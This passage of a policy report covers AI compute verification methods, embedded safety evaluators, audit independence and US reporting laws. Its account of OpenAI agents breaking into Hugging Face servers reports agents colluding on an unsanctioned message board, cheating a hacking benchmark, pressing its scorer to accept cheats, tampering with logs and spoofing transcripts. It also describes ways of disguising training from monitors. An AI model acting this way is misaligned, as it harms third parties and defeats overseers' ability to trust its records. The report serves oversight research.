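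The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps similar accounts of nuclear material. Its inspectors take a facility's opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the stock they find. They call the difference "material unaccounted for" and judge it against the measurement error. An inspector with doubts can weigh the uranium again next month, but a chip-hour leaves no physical stock behind, so a verifier who missed it must rely on any records made at the time.

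The bigger difference is that chips have more lawful uses than plutonium. Few people have an innocent reason to possess several kilograms of unaccounted-for plutonium. The chips that train a frontier model can also run a chatbot, select advertisements or simulate a protein, and an operator may switch them between these jobs several times a day. A verifier can learn from a compute account how much work is unexplained, but that work may have an ordinary explanation.

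Cloud companies already meter their customers' usage, so these audits could start soon. They would disclose how much compute each project received, which is sensitive because it hints at the size of a model still in development. They would also rely on figures from the operator's own software. Those figures may be enough for a regulator that can punish false records, but a rival state would want evidence it had gathered itself.

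### Rerunning a sample of the declared work

A verifier can check that declared work happened by repeating some of it. During a training run, the operator saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between them. It commits to these files in advance so that it cannot change them once it knows which ones the verifier wants. The verifier picks a random segment between two consecutive snapshots, runs the declared code on the declared data starting from the first, and compares the result with the second. For inference, the verifier runs the declared model on a recorded question and compares its answer with the original.

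Baker and colleagues propose running the test on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that each side secures against the other. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it knows they run the test correctly. The operator controls everything that leaves the room. It checks staff for storage devices, restricts the cables, and may have to surround the equipment with a metal cage to block radio signals. If these controls work, only a short result such as "match" or "no match" leaves the room.

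The same cluster can serve subgoal 1B by running safety tests on the declared model. Confidential Computing, a security feature in some chips, is another way to keep both the tests and the model private. AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

**How many segments to rerun.** Suppose that 1% of the declared segments are false and the verifier reruns 300 of them. Each one has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The verifier finds at least one false segment with a probability of about 95%. In general, for a false share p and n reruns:

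chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| False share of segments | Chance that a rerun exposes a false segment | Reruns | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3,200 | 96% |

The number of reruns needed hardly depends on the total number of segments, provided that total is large. If the operator has declared a million segments, 300 reruns repeat only 0.03% of the work, so even a small trusted cluster can check a very large data center. But small violations get through. In the invented data center, 1% of the month's declared compute is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of a run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Baker and colleagues therefore confine their scheme to large-scale activity, where violations are big enough to stand out from statistical noise.

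The 95% figure depends on several assumptions. The verifier must choose segments at random, after the operator has committed to its records, and the segments must be of similar size. A rerun must always expose a false segment; if it does so only half the time, the verifier needs about 600 reruns to reach 95%. Genuine segments must also always pass. This is hard to guarantee because the same AI computation can give slightly different results on different machines, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. If one genuine segment in 200 still fails, 300 reruns of completely honest work have a 78% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

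Baker and colleagues also warn that a successful rerun does not fully establish that the operator did the work when it said it did. Researchers have proposed further tests to close this gap. No one has yet built the trusted clusters to the necessary standard, and even a reliable rerun can check only the work the operator has declared.

### Recording what enters and leaves

The cables that connect a data center to the outside world are its closest equivalent to the factory gate at Votkinsk. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would sit on those cables.

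A customer's question arrives at the data center encrypted. The operator decrypts it and sends it through the device to the chips. The device computes a hash of the question, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single letter would change the hash, and nobody can work out the question from the hash. The verifier receives the hash and notes the time, while the operator stores the full text. The answer goes through the same process on its way out.

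Months later, the verifier can select some hashes and require the operator to produce the messages behind them. The operator sends the messages to a secure facility, which confirms that they match the hashes and can rerun the declared model to see whether it gives the same answers. Using the same sampling formula, Cankaya and colleagues show that if 0.1% of the records were misreported, 3,200 challenges would detect it with 96% confidence.

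Much of the design deals with mutual suspicion between the operator and the verifier. The operator fears that the device will leak the operator's secrets to the verifier, so an optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. To keep the operator from smuggling information out in parts of the traffic that nobody checks, the device also rewrites the addressing data and evens out the timing. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the device needs. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have altered, which is an advantage because inspecting a finished chip for hidden changes is extremely difficult.

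Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They intend the design for sites with 100,000 chips or more. Storage could be a burden, because the usual format for chatbot answers adds roughly 200 bytes of packaging to every token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about 200 kilobytes. An operator that sent a billion such answers a day would have to keep 200 terabytes for each day the agreement covers. This is an upper estimate, because operators can put several tokens in one package.

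The tap records only traffic entering or leaving the data center. Cankaya and colleagues say that it doesn't directly prevent undeclared work but makes the results hard to get out. It also depends on someone guarding the site so that no other cable leaves the building.

In the invented case of 15 June, the agent's connection to an outside server would have left a hash at the gateway. The hash would show a verifier only that a message left at a certain time. The verifier would learn what the message contained only if they happened to select it. The record could settle an argument about the incident afterwards, but it would not have led to the close monitor's two-day response.

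Taps between the servers inside the data center would give more direct evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that the taps could log a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and a trusted computer could compare it with the declared work. The operator would expose far more sensitive material, and researchers have not yet shown how to confirm from such a sample that a cluster ran only the claimed job. The strongest versions would also need new hardware next to the chips.

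### Measuring power and current

A sensor on a chip's power supply appeals to verifiers because they can own it and it doesn't rely on the operator's software. Recent experimental results are discouraging for using such a sensor to measure how much a chip is computing, but more hopeful for using it to identify what kind of work the chip is doing.

**How much work.** Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple model of a chip's power:

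P = r × F + P₀

A data center's total power draw is P = P₀ + rF, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power used by everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. A meter measures only P. If r were constant, the verifier could solve for F. But the measured energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. Most of the difference came from the number format, meaning how many digits the chip carries in each calculation. A high reading can therefore mean a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

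A verifier who has confirmed the number format of the declared work can narrow the range to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. Kimpson and colleagues then derive the largest amount of undeclared work that the reading leaves possible, as a share β of the machine's capacity. It is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work occupies, r_high and r_low are the ends of the range just given, and r_hidden is the lowest energy cost measured for undeclared work. The term b allows for uncertainty about the background power, and γ is how fast the chip can do the undeclared work relative to the declared kind. The worst case for the verifier comes when h is 0.42:

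energy limit = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time limit = (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The result can exceed 1 because β counts capacity in the declared number format, and the chip handles a simpler format twice as fast. So a meter alone may be unable to rule out undeclared work equal to the machine's full capacity in the declared format. This ceiling assumes that every uncertainty goes against the verifier at once. In a trial on real hardware, the researchers fit in undeclared work equal to 0.41 of capacity while keeping energy use within the range possible for honest work.

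Combining the meter with a rerun of the declared work to measure its energy use lowers the ceiling to 0.34, but only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed. No method for establishing the clock speed is ready for use, and without it the ceiling stays near 1. Adding assumptions about the kind of undeclared work and the state of the chip lowers the ceiling, β, to 0.059. That is still larger than the 4% remainder in the invented data center's account, so power readings could not have shown what the remainder was. All these figures come from one model of chip, and the researchers have not extended the formula to a whole data center.

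The current a chip draws can show whether it is training an AI model, running one (inference) or doing non-AI work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test on one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The researchers clamped a current probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen open-weight models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The most recognizable part of the signal came from the optimizer, the software that updates a model's parameters at the end of each training step. Inference has no such update.

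Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the optimizer's update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even one that escaped detection would have made a hidden project much slower.

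Chips also report their own power, temperature and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on such readings from 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads unrelated to machine learning. It reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip and needs no new equipment. But the operator's software delivers the readings, so they are weak evidence against an operator that wants to falsify them.

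Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead used a statistical model built only from recordings of permitted work. The verifier records the chip's supply current while the chip does the work the operator has declared, and the model then flags anything that looks different. Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, sampling the current about 200,000 times a second, and divided them into five-second windows. The declared work was idling and two stages of inference: reading a prompt and generating the answer. An alarm began when the model flagged three of five consecutive windows.

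The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, whether the training was undisguised or disguised in any of five ways. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The experiment used only one chip and one model of 168 million parameters, whereas frontier models run across thousands of chips. Almost all of the 8.8 hours was idle time and only about half an hour was declared inference, so the true rate of false alarms during inference could be as high as six an hour. If each of 100,000 chips had its own probe and raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. A verifier would have to watch a sample of chips or combine readings from many, and Kimpson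 tested neither.

The method also depends on a good recording of the declared work. In one version, Kimpson left idle time out of the examples of permitted work but included it in the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors could make that mistake in good faith, so Kimpson recommends that they witness the recording, spread it over several days and regularly test the monitor with training runs they know about. The operator would also have to declare every kind of work it does, and that list could be long for a company that serves many models.

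Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip's activity differed from what was declared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier distinguishes training from inference, but reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, makes the two harder to tell apart.

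A meter outside the building would be far less intrusive than a probe on each chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, looks for the rhythm of a large training run in the power draw of a whole data center. On simulated data, their method detects training when the operator has declared inference. They haven't yet tried it on a real site, where smaller jobs and other equipment add to the load in ways a simulation may not capture.

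### Building the checks into the chips

With sensors and taps, the verifier has to infer from outside what a chip has done. This would be unnecessary if the chip kept its own trustworthy record. Such a record would build on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log each job and sign a certificate stating, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data, without revealing either. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version already exists as open-source software, but that nobody has solved the harder problem of ensuring that an operator can't leave a job out of the record.

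Some proposals would go further and make the chip block prohibited work. One way is to issue licenses that expire, so that a chip slows down unless it receives a new one. The verifier could then stop a data center as well as inspect it, and a rival state with that power could use it for sabotage. As safeguards, Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the operator issue the licenses while the verifier watches.

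Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a related idea. In the version that Baker and colleagues discuss, a secure device beside the AI chip inspects the data going in and out and checks it against agreed rules. A separate device is easier to secure than a feature built into a chip whose designers care mainly about speed. Some versions could also work with chips already in use.

Existing security features have a weak record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. In 2024, by Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so the owner has to keep using the flawed chips or buy new ones. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips. On-chip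 checks are therefore more realistic for future chips than for those in today's data centers.

### What rivals could agree to check

Almost all of this research addresses a hard case, in which one state checks another that has the skill and the motive to cheat. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) think verification could widen the range of risks on which China and the United States can cooperate. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November with authors from both countries, describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. But they judge that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. They present the work as preparation for more capable AI systems, which leaves open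 whether the two countries could agree on any particular check today.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. Starting from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Verifying some of them would require only existing hardware, and checks on AI work in data centers could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. This is compatible with Baker and colleagues' warning about determined states, because the timeline depends on someone funding the research.

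There is some interest in China as well. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of a Tsinghua University research center, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that modern cryptography can prove such things to an outsider without revealing the model's parameters or data. This is mathematically possible, but doing it for a frontier model at full scale remains a research problem.

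The 1987 missile treaty banned objects that inspectors could recognize. Chips have many lawful uses, so an AI agreement would have to define which uses are forbidden. Kimpson suggests instead requiring operators to declare every workload and treating anything undeclared as a breach, whatever its purpose. This would make the inspector's job much easier, but companies would have to account for ordinary commercial work and would risk an investigation each time they forgot to update a declaration.

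A government that oversees companies on its own territory has an easier task. Unlike a foreign inspector, it can require access to billing records and job logs, question staff under oath and prosecute anyone who falsifies a record. Counting chips, auditing compute accounts and reading the operator's logs are possible with present technology and would catch a careless or moderately dishonest company. Independent sensors and trusted clusters become worth the trouble when the verifier has reason to think the operator would forge the logs.

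## Outside evaluators inside the developer

Chip sensors and job logs can show that a company trained a model in March and was running it in June, but not what the training rewarded, what the model had permission to do in June, or whether the company's engineers were worried about it. An embedded evaluator looks for these things in training records, internal documents and conversations with staff.

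### What an insider can see

Training incentives are hard to judge from outside. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and if it gives full marks to attempts that cheat, the model learns to cheat. The chips still draw about as much power as in a clean run. An evaluator with the training records can read the attempts that scored well, and with snapshots of the model from different points in the run, can also work out when a bad habit appeared.

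Internal deployment can reveal failures that pre-release tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. An outside tester who had only rerun the existing evaluations would probably have missed the failures too.

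An evaluator with inside access can also test a developer's safeguards knowing how they work. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

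Evaluators also benefit from talking to staff, who often know about problems before anyone has written them down. Without those conversations, an evaluator who can read every document still has to guess which ones matter. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

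### How much an audit can establish

In 2026 a group of researchers proposed AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale that ranks audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level the auditor largely believes what the company says, and at the highest the auditor assumes the company may be lying.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor works from | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
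|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks | Queries to the model, company documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Several models, some without safeguards; sample logs; records of decisions; staff from several departments | Negligence; test results that the company has cherry-picked | Hidden training runs; long-running concealment |
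| 3: high | Several years | All models and their parameters, detailed logs, internal messages about safety, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems | Entirely new ways of cheating; compromised chip supply |

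The scale's designers recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judge level 3 at least very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. They thought heavy early investment might make level 3 feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain. Level 4 needs much of the same hardware as verification between rival states, and that hardware is unfinished.

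Most outside testing has so far examined models and produced little direct evidence about the companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to safety claims. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. That is deeper technical access than level 1 requires. For the company's own practices, however, METR relied on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

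At level 2, an auditor also confirms that the system it tested is the one the company deployed. The UK's AISI could not do this with GPT-5.5 in April. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

### Six days at OpenAI

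In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let METR investigate. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in all, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first offered two days, then invited the team back twice.

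The team read the agents' messages to one another and the transcripts of their reasoning and actions. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that within four hours the agents had found a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the test's scoring program accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked.

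Hugging Face could find evidence of the break-in on its own servers but could hardly have worked out this motive from that evidence. The motive matters for prevention because an agent acting to satisfy a scorer may do something similar in a test unrelated to Hugging Face.

Agents had spoofed 7% of the transcripts the team examined, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. An auditor who trusts the logs can therefore be wrong about what an agent did even if the company has been honest.

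The inquiry was limited in scope and access. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July. METR explains, in a text reproduced in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, that earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure fell outside this main period. The team also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. The team therefore could not change one detail of the task and see whether the agents would still have attacked.

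There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 at list prices, which OpenAI paid. The team acknowledged in its report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers," according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One agent's summary of a deceptive code submission did not make clear that the submission was malicious. Most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. The team found no sign that the agents had lied, but it would not be safe to rely on closely related models when investigating a more capable and more deceptive one.

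METR said that, apart from the redactions noted in its report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. This lets readers judge how far the company shaped the text. The later publication on OpenAI's monitoring system gave readers less information for judging this. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed.

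METR's report on the attack came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the period it studied. It did little to speed up the response to that incident, but its findings could help OpenAI and others notice the next one. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies systematically log cases of agent misbehavior and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

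### From a pledge to signed agreements

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," in the words of Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

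OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements. Apollo Research and METR study whether models act against their developers' intentions. Transluce examines the quality of safety tests, and Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. The table lists the terms reported by Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the newsletter thezvi, Boise State Public Radio and Mother Jones.

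| Evaluator | Task and length | Access | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards; investment planned over five years | "Comparable to an employee's" | Can speak directly to employees | Can report incidents; no settled rules |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly subvert their developer, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Selected models, snapshots, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI may withhold items for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
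| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehavior in one large reinforcement learning run; a second, broader assessment awaits agreement | Snapshots, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run | OpenAI's general offer of discussions where an evaluation needs them | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Nothing on models that remain internal |
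| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's general offer of discussions where an evaluation needs them | Findings as the work goes on; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The Anthropic row, which looks the most generous, describes what the company intends to do. Anthropic said in September that many details were still unsettled and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI's terms are narrower but more specific, so outsiders can hold the company to them.

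Apollo's engagement is much larger than METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will put in about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for METR's three. The engagement's length would fit level 2 of the assurance scale, but its reliance on models and records that OpenAI selects would fit less well, because an auditor at that level needs reason to believe that the selection is representative.

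Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Von Arx pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee approaches Apollo without approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team. METR had proposed in October that evaluators ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than that proposal.

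thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic lists that task among the purposes of embedded evaluation. The omission limits what OpenAI's program can tell a government, since a company may have excellent monitoring software and still overrule the people who read its warnings.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The published terms give assessors deep access in places, but not the kind of access an employee has. The restrictions on informal conversation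 matter most, because an outsider with a fixed list of contacts is unlikely to hear about a problem nobody thought to include in the scope.

The agreements also do little to speed up the response to an incident. In the invented example, the agent's outside connection on 15 June would be relevant to one of the claims Apollo will assess, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. But Apollo will publish its findings in two reports, so a government that relied on them might learn of the connection months later. To respond as quickly as the close monitor in that example, an embedded evaluator would need live access to the logs and permission to call someone with the power to stop the model.

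### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in early October. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and said that talking to METR was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had also spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and believed these warnings were the real reason he was fired. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property,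 which he denied. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, in their open letter, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the company's full statement, which says the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter described. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It did not publish the evidence, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

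Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements which account is right. Companies have a real interest in confidentiality, and CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying proprietary information to rivals. Either way, OpenAI employees now know that three colleagues who worked closely with outside safety groups lost their jobs in a dispute over what they shared, and some will say less to Apollo and Transluce as a result. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, with protection for anyone who follows them, would help both employees and evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back.

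### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies also do other business together. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its model, Claude. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on evaluator independence. Among other conditions, they asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

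METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it is discussing self-funded work at Anthropic. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Goodfire's position is also awkward because, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

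None of this proves that an evaluator will bias its findings. The best evidence on how much such arrangements matter comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). State rules already required environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

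The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the arrangement for about half the plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated a sample of the pollution readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke and dust, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

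The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat visits. It also concerned a quantity that a second team could measure again, whereas no instrument can check an AI evaluator's judgment that training did not encourage deception. Two competent teams might disagree about that in good faith, which makes it harder to catch an evaluator who has been too lenient. This is a reason to care more about who hires the evaluator.

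Parts of the Gujarat design would carry over to frontier AI. A public body could choose the evaluator, pay it from a pool funded by all frontier developers, and have a second evaluator rerun some of the tests. Random assignment would be harder because few organizations can do the work, and each would need to satisfy several rival developers that it could keep their secrets from one another.

### Inspectors who stay for years

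Other industries have long had resident overseers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual identity, security and radiation checks. The owner's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The law thus already requires nuclear plants to give government inspectors a version of what Amodei and Altman promised.

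The nuclear industry pays for most of this through fees to the commission, but a plant's owner does not choose its inspectors or negotiate their scope. Bank supervision works similarly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, keeps examiners at the largest banks year-round and covers its costs by charging the banks it supervises.

People who spend years in the same building as a company's staff may come to see things as the company does, which is called regulatory capture. The nuclear commission therefore limits an inspector to seven years at one site. The Comptroller's office rotates the examiner in charge of a large bank about every five years, and federal law bars senior examiners, for one year after they leave government, from taking a job with a bank they recently examined. These rules don't remove the problem. David Beim's 2009 review for the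 Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, found that the New York Fed's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks before the financial crisis.

A drawback of rotating inspectors is that each new one has to learn the site. This might matter less at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant, since models and tools change so quickly that an experienced inspector's knowledge also goes out of date. The job market is a bigger problem, because the few frontier developers pay far more than nonprofits or governments and want to hire the same people who are good at evaluating models. A sensible minimum would be to make evaluators wait a year or more before joining a company they have assessed, although this would make recruitment harder.

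### Voluntary and compulsory audits

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI says that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. If a company refuses an auditor's request for records, the auditor can complain publicly or resign.

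Illinois will require audits from 2028, so developers covered by the law will no longer be able to avoid one by declining to sign an agreement. California is taking a different approach with a registry of auditors, which could help developers and agencies find qualified ones and let the state exclude those who do poor work.

Requiring audits is not enough by itself. Gujarat's auditors missed most of the plants that were breaking the particulate limit, even though the audits were compulsory. If developers in Illinois can choose and pay any auditor willing to take the job, the state may get similarly unreliable audits. A registry like California's would do more good if a public body used it to assign auditors than if developers chose from it themselves.

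## Oversight from a distance: reports, incident notices and customer checks

An overseer with no staff inside a developer learns only what others notice and then choose, or are required, to pass on. How much the overseer learns depends largely on what the law requires developers and their suppliers to report, and on how well the law protects employees who speak up.

### What California and New York require

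The two main US reporting laws are California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. SB 53, formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*), took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

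| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | 72 hours |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same |
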